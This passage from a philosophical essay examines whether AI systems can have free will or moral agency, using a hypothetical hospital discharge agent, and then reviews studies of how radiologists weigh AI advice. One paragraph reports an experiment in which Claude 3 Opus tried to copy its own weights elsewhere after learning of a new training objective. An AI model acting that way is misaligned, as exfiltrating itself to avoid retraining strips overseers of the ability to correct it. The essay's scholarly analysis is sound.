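Christian List, whose test for the responsibility of companies appeared earlier, thinks that some AI systems could have free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), he sets three conditions, which he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
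- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp does not. Under the third condition, an intention makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. When a committee member raises an arm to vote, the intention to vote yes passes this test, but the exact state of every neuron does not, because a slightly different state would also have raised the arm.

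List argues that we should apply the same criteria to machines as to people. Software can't be ruled out for consisting of mindless operations, since human beings consist of mindless cells. Deterministic circuits don't rule it out either, because a description of only a system's beliefs and goals fits many different detailed states of the hardware, and those states may lead to different actions. More than one future can therefore be open at the level at which we talk about choices. List wants to keep the requirement that an agent could have acted otherwise, unlike the philosophers who gave it up because of Frankfurt's story of Jones and Black.

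To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe a simulated town whose inhabitants each run on a language model with a written memory. The designers gave one inhabitant the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its plans. It would be difficult to explain what those conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

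Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way really is a believer. The obvious worry is that agency then depends on the observer, and it seems odd that the same system should be an agent for one person and not for another. A householder may find it useful to think that the thermostat "wants" the room at twenty degrees, and an engineer who could follow every operation in the simulated town would never need to mention a party.

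List replies that the success of the intentional stance is evidence of agency but does not constitute it. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains so much, without thinking that their explanations create it. He argues that we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a chooser explains it clearly better than the alternatives do. A thermostat fails this test. So does a chess computer, because we can describe it just as well as a rule that turns each position into the next.

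This answers the thermostat objection, but the evidence for agency still depends partly on the observer. List suggests that a system may qualify as an agent if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible, and what is infeasible depends on who is explaining and with what tools. If researchers learned to read large networks easily, some of the evidence for agency would weaken even though the systems had not changed.

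Software that only reads head scans probably fails List's test even at Level III. It turns an image into a probability and compares that with a threshold, and calling this a choice adds nothing to the description. A language-model agent that planned discharges across a hospital, taking account of beds and test results, would be more likely to pass.

On List's account, free will is necessary for responsibility, but it would not be enough to make that agent responsible for anything. He treats free will as a descriptive notion that helps to explain behaviour, and responsibility as a normative one that also requires moral agency, including a capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly meet his three conditions for free will, but they largely lack this capacity and we do not hold them responsible. List leaves open whether future systems might meet the further requirements. Others reject an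 earlier step in his argument, including Keshet, who argues that sampling an output is not choosing at all.

### Whether language models choose consistently

List's first condition requires fairly stable beliefs and goals, and he acknowledges the objection that a language model may answer differently when someone rewords the question. Researchers have tested this by checking whether language models show the consistency that the rational-choice model requires.

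Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and made them choose which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with 25 per cent if choices were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with their highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

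Coherent values can still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. Probably nobody at its developer chose that ratio.

The results for moral dilemmas were less orderly. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in a second study, with 474 new participants and reworded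 dilemmas, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from an online forum. A model biased towards "no" might oppose admitting the woman if a doctor asked "Should we admit her?" and oppose discharging her if the doctor asked "Should we send her home?"

A fourth study looked for the cause by comparing versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version its developer had tuned to be a good chatbot showed both biases, but the untuned version did not. This looks like another unintended value judgement. People rated answers by how a good chatbot should behave, and training on those ratings apparently also produced a preference for inaction.

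Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

Two studies from late 2026 tested the structure of moral choices more strictly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. The seven principles make 21 pairs. Each model compared every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 complete sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

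In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more probable answer in every pair. The model followed its ranking with at least 90 per cent probability throughout in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Swapping the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, the swap moved physical harm from worst to second least bad.

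The test that produced the 36 is severe, because each set contains 35 triples and a single cycle fails the whole set. A model that chose at random would pass about once in 400 attempts, while one that produced cycles in 1 per cent of triples could fail up to about a third of its sets. The result therefore conflicts less with that of Mazeika and colleagues than it first appears. The effect of averaging is a bigger problem for their conclusion. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models produced a neat ranking much like the typical human one. For three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

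Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that several rankings describe a language model's preferences better than one ranking with random noise. They tested seven open models on jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Random noise around one ranking could not explain the size of such inconsistencies, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, usually predicted unseen choices at least as well and often better. On the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe one model's choices, while describing another's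 took nearly five. Describing human answers, pooled from many people, took between two and three.

The two studies disagree about mixtures. Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of their 60 sets, fewer than a single ranking did. Wasson's group required an exact fit, whereas Chawla and colleagues tested which description predicted best and allowed for some random answers, so both results could be correct. Chawla and colleagues also concede that a mixture is hard to distinguish from noise that affects several comparisons at once.

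Consistency varies with the subject too. On the portfolios, eleven of Buchanan and Foster's twelve models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for transitivity, and the twelfth scored 0.857. But adding a third portfolio, plainly worse than one of the original two, often changed how strongly a model preferred one of those two over the other. This rarely matters when one option is far better, but it can tip a close decision, such as whether to treat a patient near the treatment threshold.

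Most of these experiments did not involve medical decisions, although according to Dolan one dilemma in Cheung's study was whether to allow medically assisted suicide. Both Wasson's team and Buchanan and Foster made the models answer without reasoning first, so the same models might do better with time to deliberate. Wasson and colleagues add that passing would not prove much, because a process with no moral content could also produce a consistent ranking. Failing matters more, because if the order of the options explains an answer better than any stable goal does, the case for calling the system a chooser is weaker by List's own standard.

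Inconsistency also makes it harder to say who set the ratio. If a hospital let such a model weigh missed bleeds against needless treatment, the model might in effect apply a threshold of 10 per cent to one patient and 20 per cent to the next, because a contractor listed "discharge" before "admit" in one template and after it in another. The contractor would have influenced patients' treatment without knowing that there was a value judgement to make.

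## Whether an AI system can be a moral agent

Moral agency requires more than choosing, as List's example of the great apes suggests, but philosophers disagree about what else it requires. To test their answers, suppose the hospital gives the woman's case to a language-model agent, which runs a scan-reading program, reads her notes, checks how many beds are free and sends her home with the bleed. Could she fairly blame this discharge agent?

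### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give the least demanding definition of a moral agent. They count something as an agent if it can change its state in response to a stimulus (interactivity), change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and change the rules that govern these changes (adaptability). It is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. It needs no free will, feelings or mental states, so they speak of "mind-less morality" and extend moral agency to animals and organisations.

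Whether something passes depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to describe. Suppose the discharge agent keeps notes on past patients and uses them to rewrite its own checklist. A nurse who sees only its decisions will find that its rules change, so at that level the system is adaptable. It isn't adaptable at the level of an engineer who also sees the instructions for rewriting the checklist, because those stay the same. Moral evaluation also depends on the observer, who sets a threshold on something measurable. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

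This lets people deal with harmful software without first settling whether it has a mind. If the discharge agent keeps sending bleeding patients home, the hospital can identify it as the source of the harm and withdraw it. Floridi and Sanders therefore separate accountability from responsibility. They hold that an agent is accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but responsible only if it also had the right intentional states, such as beliefs and aims.

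Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that this separation cannot hold, because morality is about evaluating conduct, and calling something a moral agent already implies that we can evaluate it as responsible. Floridi and Sanders could reply that people praise and correct dogs without thinking them responsible for anything. That reply is fair, but it makes the dispute partly about what "moral agent" means. If a moral agent is a being whom others can fairly blame, then accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense is not enough for moral agency. It is closer to causal responsibility with a safety standard attached. A hospital could use their threshold to work out what to fix, but the woman couldn't use it to decide whom to resent, because it gives the same verdict on a radiologist who skims a scan and one who studies it but misses an almost invisible line.

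*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how people and computers differ. It also raises the question of whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders had not explored this question deeply.

### Purposes that come from people

*Computer systems* (Johnson, 2006) argues that computer systems cannot be moral agents. Johnson takes five conditions for action from standard theories: the agent has an internal mental state, the agent behaves outwardly, the state causes the behaviour, the behaviour has an effect, and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Computers plausibly meet all of these except the first, because the mental state must include an "intending to act". In Johnson's example, John believes Mary is about to do something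 terrible, wants to stop her, and shoots her. Jack has the same beliefs and desires and a gun within reach but never forms the intention to act, a difference Johnson attributes to the two men's freedom.

Johnson argues that computers are not moral agents but are still moral entities, which means they are not morally neutral. The same is true of a landmine. It can kill a child years after a war with no one operating it, but its designers made it explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to bury it. Their purposes explain the death even though none of them meant to kill that child. For Johnson, an investigator should therefore examine the designer, the device and the user together. This also applies to a program that learns, because its designers set up how it learns. If they cannot foresee what it will do, they are taking a risk and should be careful. On this view, the woman's complaint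 is against the developer and the hospital, and the discharge agent is part of what they did to her.

Johnson's argument about freedom is weaker than the landmine example. Johnson calls human freedom non-deterministic and "somewhat mysterious", and says that we cannot know whether a computer could be non-deterministic in the same way. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, but it does not support Johnson's conclusion that they never can be. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, makes a similar argument that does not depend on freedom being mysterious, which is that machines may choose their actions, but their designers have fixed the beliefs and desires behind those choices.

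That describes a thermostat better than it describes a language model. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) points out that engineers write the algorithm that trains a model, but not the concepts and rules that the model ends up with. The discharge agent's developer might be surprised by its reasons for sending the woman home. Still, a system can have aims that nobody planned and be unable to question them. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) compares current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' values through data and feedback, and the systems cannot critically revise them.

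Formosa and colleagues go further and deny that current AI has even basic agency, which they grant to a bacterium swimming towards food. They argue that the bacterium adapts to its surroundings in order to survive, while the AI system optimises a goal that someone specified for it. Chai and Railton, by contrast, see little reason to deny that a sponge larva looking for a place to settle, or a robot vacuum cleaner, is an agent of a very limited kind. Getting a goal from an outside source can't be enough to disqualify a system, because the bacterium got its goal from evolution and the radiologist got hers from her teachers. Some philosophers think that whether a system can make a goal its own depends on whether it can feel.

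### Whether a moral agent must feel

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would never feel guilt, sympathy or pain. Véliz thinks that algorithms lack these feelings too, though they resemble people in far fewer ways than zombies do.

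Véliz argues that moral agents act for moral reasons, and that a reason is something that matters to the agent. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, the zombie may step back, but it has no idea what hurting is, so it is doubtful that her pain was its reason. A program can follow a rule that stands in for a reason, such as "do not make people cry", but that rule would wrongly forbid vaccinating children. Véliz does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what some pain is like.

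Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies by examining four capacities that a moral agent needs: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. None of them seems to depend on experience. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, but the belief still leads a traveller to pack her passport. The concept of pain is a harder case, but when we think about other people's pain, we use a concept that doesn't involve feeling it. We can understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what the octopus feels. Semler then imagines a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no conscious experience. It has injured someone, and it explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Anyone who thinks the zombie is not responsible must explain why conscious experience would make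 it so.

Véliz would answer that everyone in these examples has felt something. People extend their understanding to the octopus from their own limited experience of pleasure and pain, which a zombie lacks. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness and that the argument is partly speculative. But to establish that feeling is necessary, Véliz would have to show that moral understanding cannot develop without it, and the human case shows only how it develops in humans.

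Psychopaths are possible evidence that moral agency requires feeling. Véliz notes that they can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but lack remorse and sympathy. Véliz thinks this lack explains why they cannot appreciate morality. Semler suggests that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or that the cause may be wider problems with governing their own conduct. Psychopaths also feel pleasure and pain, so they lack much less than a zombie does.

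Formosa and colleagues agree with Semler that a limited form of moral agency is possible without consciousness, though they think no present system has it. They also hold that only a conscious being can be a moral patient. A future discharge agent might therefore wrong the woman, although nobody would wrong it by deleting it. An infant, by contrast, is a moral patient but not a moral agent.

### Recognising, reacting and owning

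Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because one can only program it. This is less obvious now that a language-model agent may cancel a patient's discharge when a nurse types that the patient takes a blood thinner. To decide whether the agent has responded to a reason, we need an account of what that involves, and John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential one in *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

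Fischer and Ravizza look at the mechanism that actually produces an action, such as a person's ordinary deliberation. In their view, a person has the control that responsibility requires if that mechanism is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. This explains why Jones is responsible in Frankfurt's story. His own deliberation would have responded to different reasons, even though Black would have prevented him from acting on them.

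Moderate responsiveness sets a demanding standard for recognising reasons and a lenient one for reacting to them. The person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. A doctor who saw a headache as a reason for a scan, but never a fractured skull as one, would fail this standard. The person meets the standard for reacting if, in at least one possible situation, the same mechanism would lead her to act differently because she had sufficient reason to. A radiologist who knows she should reread her scans, but would do so only if her job depended on it, can therefore still be responsible for not rereading them.

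To own the mechanism, she must see herself as the source of what she does and accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for it. She must also base this view of herself on appropriate evidence. Children normally acquire this view because adults treat them as answerable, so it does not matter that other people trained them.

Language models recognise many reasons. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, found that models agreed almost completely with people about how responsible patients were for smoking, drinking, taking drugs or eating badly. The models also judged patients who had given up the habit less responsible for their illness, so a relevant fact changed their judgements. But models also change their answers when nothing relevant has changed, as they did when Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of two wrongs. That makes it harder to find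 the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. A discharge agent that notices the blood thinner in one template and disregards it in another does not reliably recognise it as a reason.

The same healthcare study found that models refused to act on their judgements of responsibility, which shows that a model's judgements are a poor guide to its decisions. The models may have recognised a reason without reacting to it. But many doctors think that a patient's fault should not affect her treatment, and a model that followed this principle would behave in the same way, so the finding does not show that models ignore reasons.

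The standard for reacting is low, and Sekatskaya argues that current models meet a standard of this kind. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims conflict when, for example, someone asks for an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel. No fixed rule settles such cases, so the model has to weigh the aims against each other. Sekatskaya also cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to another location. In one setting it tried this in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent when it had no information about a new training objective. Its behaviour depended on what it had learned about its situation, as reacting requires.

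Ownership is the hardest condition for a language-model agent to meet. After the woman loses the use of her arm, the discharge agent might write that it made the decision and was wrong or, given a different prompt, that it is only a tool and the hospital decided. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether either statement expresses a settled view that rests on evidence. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews experiments in which models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour when asked. Other experiments found limited and highly unreliable introspection. A model's account of itself is therefore sometimes informed by the facts, but this falls well short of a stable acceptance that others may blame it.

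### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no language model of the present kind can own what it does. The argument concerns systems built on transformers, the network design behind most language models, and runs as follows:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
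3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither of the required capacities, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A commitment is something an agent takes on and can later defend or disown. A person who deceives a friend can answer for it, but a person who injures someone during an epileptic seizure has not expressed any commitment. Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought means something to them. Keshet calls the thermometer's intentionality derived and the person's intrinsic.

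Keshet holds that free will does not have to escape causation and that randomness could not supply it. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and usually picks one by a weighted random draw. If the discharge agent sends the woman home on one run and keeps her in on the next, the draw may be the only difference. This is a good reason not to treat the variation as choice, but it does not show that the model cannot choose. Developers can remove the draw by making the model always pick the most probable token, and we would still have to ask whether it had weighed any reasons.

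Many people who think machines could be responsible would accept that responsibility requires commitments. The claim about transformers is more open to dispute. Keshet supports it by arguing that training rewards a model for matching patterns in text, not for grasping meaning or truth, and that models trained on text alone connect words only to other words.

Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. According to Sekatskaya, critics who point to next-token prediction confuse the objective of training with the mechanism it produces. If the best way to predict text is to build a model of the world, training may produce one. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, but we have true beliefs anyway.

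Keshet replies that a system may produce the same outputs as a person from the same inputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Sekatskaya cites research on Claude models that found an internal workspace where the model handles complex problems before it writes anything. This makes it harder to dismiss the model as a table of inputs and outputs. It does not prove that the model's states mean anything to it, but Keshet never explains what evidence would, and without some test, facts about the architecture cannot settle the matter either way.

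Compatibilists think that free will can exist even if everything has a cause. Keshet agrees with them that responsiveness to reasons is what matters, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a transformer's behaviour. Correlations and reasons could both govern it, however. The firing of neurons governs a radiologist's behaviour, and she still orders a second scan because the patient takes a blood thinner. To show that a transformer does not respond to reasons, Keshet would need evidence about how its behaviour changes when the reasons change. That evidence is mixed.

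Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. It fits pretraining, in which a model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct earlier tokens. But the claim that "sampling is not used during training" is not true of current models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning. The model samples whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may depend on whether code runs or a proof is valid, so this stage of training can reward correct answers.

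Agents that use tools also receive results from outside the text they have written. A discharge agent could order a second scan, compare it with its prediction and change its plan. If its developers then trained it on what happened to thousands of patients, its use of the word "bleed" would depend on real bleeds as well as on other words. Chai and Railton regard this kind of learning, from the difference between an action's expected and actual results, as central to both agency and intelligence.

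These corrections weaken the claim that a model's words have no connection to the world, but they do less to weaken the claim that it cannot regard its actions as its own. Keshet points out that a reasoning model typically picks the best of several answers by likelihood, consistency or a score that someone else defined. Reinforcement learning also relies on such a score. A model could learn to avoid missing bleeds without treating the woman's injury as something it did.

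Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, accepts that responsibility requires commitments but thinks we can detect them in behaviour. The paper proposes looking for a system that keeps pursuing an aim as well as its resources allow, changing its methods when its own limits change. A radiologist who is committed to finding bleeds might switch to a checklist when she is tired. An evaluator could cut the discharge agent's working memory and see whether it starts writing down which patients take blood thinners. This is more informative than asking the agent what it cares about. But a chess program that searches differently when memory runs short might come close to passing, even though it has no commitment to winning that it could defend or give up. Fleig-Goldstein also quotes the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's view that a committed person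 must be ready to criticise herself, or to accept criticism, when she falls short, a readiness that an agent may lack even if it adapts well.

### Whether anyone could hold it to account

Some philosophers would refuse to hold the discharge agent responsible even if it had every capacity discussed so far, because they think blame serves social functions that a machine cannot take part in. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", since nothing can punish a being that does not value its freedom. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, reach a similar conclusion about diagnostic software. They think that sanctions discourage wrongdoing only if people see them as a response to someone's own act, so the agent must be able to recognise the act as its own. Fenoglio describes commitment as a standing within a community, whose members can challenge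 one another, impose sanctions and withdraw trust, so a model does not acquire it by passing a test, however capable it becomes.

One reply is that a wrongdoer can deserve blame even when nobody can hold them to account. A doctor who falsifies a report and dies that evening can never be punished or make amends, but she was still responsible. Semler similarly allows that a being without feelings might deserve praise, even though praise meant to make it happy would be pointless. This reply works for a single wrongdoer like the doctor, but it is less convincing for a whole class of beings that nobody could ever hold to account, because it is unclear what calling them responsible would change.

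Another reply is that institutions could change. Companies cannot be imprisoned, but they pay fines out of their own funds. A legislature could require a discharge agent to have a compensation fund and could suspend its licence after serious errors. Fenoglio leaves open whether such arrangements could one day give an artificial system the necessary standing. For now, though, the developer or the hospital would supply the money and have most of the motive to avoid another fine.

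Reasoning with the agent is already possible to some extent. The woman's daughter could ask it why it ignored the blood thinner, object to its answer and receive an apology. But the explanation might not match the process that led to the discharge. And while she could reasonably expect a radiologist who apologised to remember the mistake, the agent could repeat it with the next patient unless someone stored the lesson in its memory or retrained it.

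Véliz's main practical worry is that blaming algorithms would let the people behind them escape responsibility. This worry is a good reason to be careful about what hospitals and developers say after an accident, but it does not show that machines can't be moral agents. If several parties can each be fully responsible for the same harm, an artificial agent's guilt would not by itself reduce the hospital's.

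### What more decision autonomy adds

A hospital cannot turn its discharge agent into a moral agent by letting it act without a doctor's approval, because this adds none of the disputed capacities. The agent gains no feelings and doesn't start to regard the discharges as its own. If it ignored blood thinners before, it still does, and there is no longer a doctor who might point this out. Chai and Railton list self-reflection and regulating one's conduct by norms as abilities separate from autonomy.

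Autonomy could still help a system develop some of these capacities. Chai and Railton give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached champion level in chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input, because it learned from the results of its own moves. A discharge agent could learn from its patients in the same way only if it found out what happened to them and changed as a result. If the hospital never tells it about the woman's arm, or if its developer has frozen its weights and it keeps no memory between cases, it can discharge patients unsupervised for years without learning from any of them.

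## Whether the human overseer really chooses

If the discharge agent cannot deserve blame, people will probably blame its overseer, the person assigned to check, correct or stop it. In the version of the woman's case where software advised that there was no bleed, the overseer was the radiologist who looked, agreed and signed. Blaming her assumes that she weighed the advice as evidence, had her own view to compare with it, and had the time and power to reject it. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

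### Weighing advice as evidence

Suppose the software flags 90 per cent of scans with a bleed and clears 90 per cent of healthy ones. These rates are fairly realistic. Three systems in routine use flagged 93 to 97 per cent of bleeds and cleared 75 to 92 per cent of healthy scans, by the counts in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the patients have a bleed, about the rate that *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* gives for patients with injuries. Among 1,000 patients, the software flags 90 of the 100 who have a bleed and 90 of the 900 who don't, so a flagged patient has only a 50 per cent chance of having a bleed.

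A radiologist who has read the scan should start from her own estimate instead of the 10 per cent average. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the chance of a bleed divided by the chance of no bleed. The software flags 90 per cent of bleeds and 10 per cent of healthy scans, so a flag is nine times as likely if there is a bleed:

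odds after the flag = odds before the flag × 9.

If the radiologist's own reading gives a 2 per cent chance of a bleed, the flag raises the odds from 2:98 to 18:98, a chance of 15.5 per cent. If her reading gives 1 per cent, the flag raises it to only 8.3 per cent. With a treatment threshold of 10 per cent, she should treat the patient in the first case and send the patient home in the second. Two careful radiologists whose own estimates differ by one percentage point could therefore see the same flag and rightly make opposite decisions. Few people could say why they believed 2 per cent and not 1, so the decision alone is poor evidence of how well an overseer weighed the advice.

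An all-clear from the software divides the odds of a bleed by nine. Suppose the radiologist noticed the thin bright line on the woman's scan and thought there was a 30 per cent chance of a bleed. The all-clear should lower her estimate to 4.5 per cent, and she should agree to the discharge. She would have been wrong about the bleed, but her reasoning would have followed the model of rational choice exactly.

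### When doctor and software rely on the same features

These calculations are valid only if the radiologist's impression of the scan does not help predict the software's result, both among patients with a bleed and among those without one. That condition fails if she and the software rely on the same features of the image.

Suppose her 2 per cent estimate came from a faint patch that can also appear when a patient moves during the scan. Among scans with such a patch, the software might flag 90 per cent of those with a bleed but also 60 per cent of those without one. A flag then multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises her estimate to 3 per cent rather than 15.5, because it is mostly a response to the patch she has already taken into account.

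The same problem can make an all-clear too reassuring. Software that finds 90 per cent of all bleeds might find only 20 per cent of the thin ones at the surface of the brain. It would then clear 80 per cent of scans with such a bleed, compared with 90 per cent of healthy scans. An all-clear should therefore lower the radiologist's estimate only from 30 per cent to about 28 per cent, and she should keep the woman in hospital. To know this, she needs the software's error rate for thin bleeds, which she cannot work out from the overall figure of 90 per cent. If the developer never measured it, or the hospital never passed it on, she cannot weigh the advice correctly however careful she is.

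Doctors and software make some different mistakes. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covered 3,902 head scans, the programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist caught 16 of these, and only the software found the other eight. A radiologist who combined the software's results well with her own reading could therefore do better than she would alone.

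### How radiologists combine the evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared 227 radiologists with the Bayesian standard. The radiologists read chest X-rays and reported how likely each disease was, with and without an AI system's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

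The AI system was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates about 18 per cent of the way towards them, but did not become more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they gave high confidence that a disease was absent, and reduced it when they were uncertain. Clinical history, which the system did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy. Extra information cannot make a perfect Bayesian less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have combined the evidence badly.

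Agarwal and colleagues identified two errors, the first of which was giving the AI too little weight. In their best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.88, where a Bayesian would give each a weight of 1. These weights are exponents on the odds, so in the head-scan example, a flag that should multiply the odds by 9 would multiply them by only about 1.8. A radiologist who used these weights on a patient whose risk she had put at 2 per cent would raise it to a little over 5 per cent and send the patient home, although the correct figure would be 15.5 per cent.

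Giving the AI's predictions too little weight would waste some of their benefit but would not by itself make decisions worse. Radiologists also made a second error that could. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that usually leads the system to predict a 60 per cent chance of disease, but this time it predicts 30 per cent. She may become more worried because 30 per cent is higher than the average patient's risk, when she should be reassured because it is lower than usual for such a shadow. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ignoring this overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings. In those readings, seeing the prediction made radiologists less accurate.

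*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model working alone scored higher than the doctors did.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, had already argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," he said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Having a doctor check every AI reading so that somebody is responsible for it may not help the patient. But results varied widely between radiologists, and 48 per cent of them did improve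 with the AI's help.

### Over-reliance and the independent view

Doctors who on average give advice too little weight may still follow it when it is wrong. The tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions is called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

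These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice, so part of the difference may come from right advice helping. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

The 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the software marked a bulge that was not there, inexperienced readers called 23.3 per cent of scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers called 63.3 per cent unremarkable either way. Each group contributed only 30 readings in each condition, so this is weak evidence that experience protects readers completely,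 and the mammography results suggest that it doesn't.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software for finding collapsed lungs, points out that the junior doctors who gain most from correct advice are also the ones wrong advice can harm most. A hospital that leaves the night shift to a trainee with good software may therefore greatly improve its average accuracy but have a poor check on the software's mistakes.

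Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the problem. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower.

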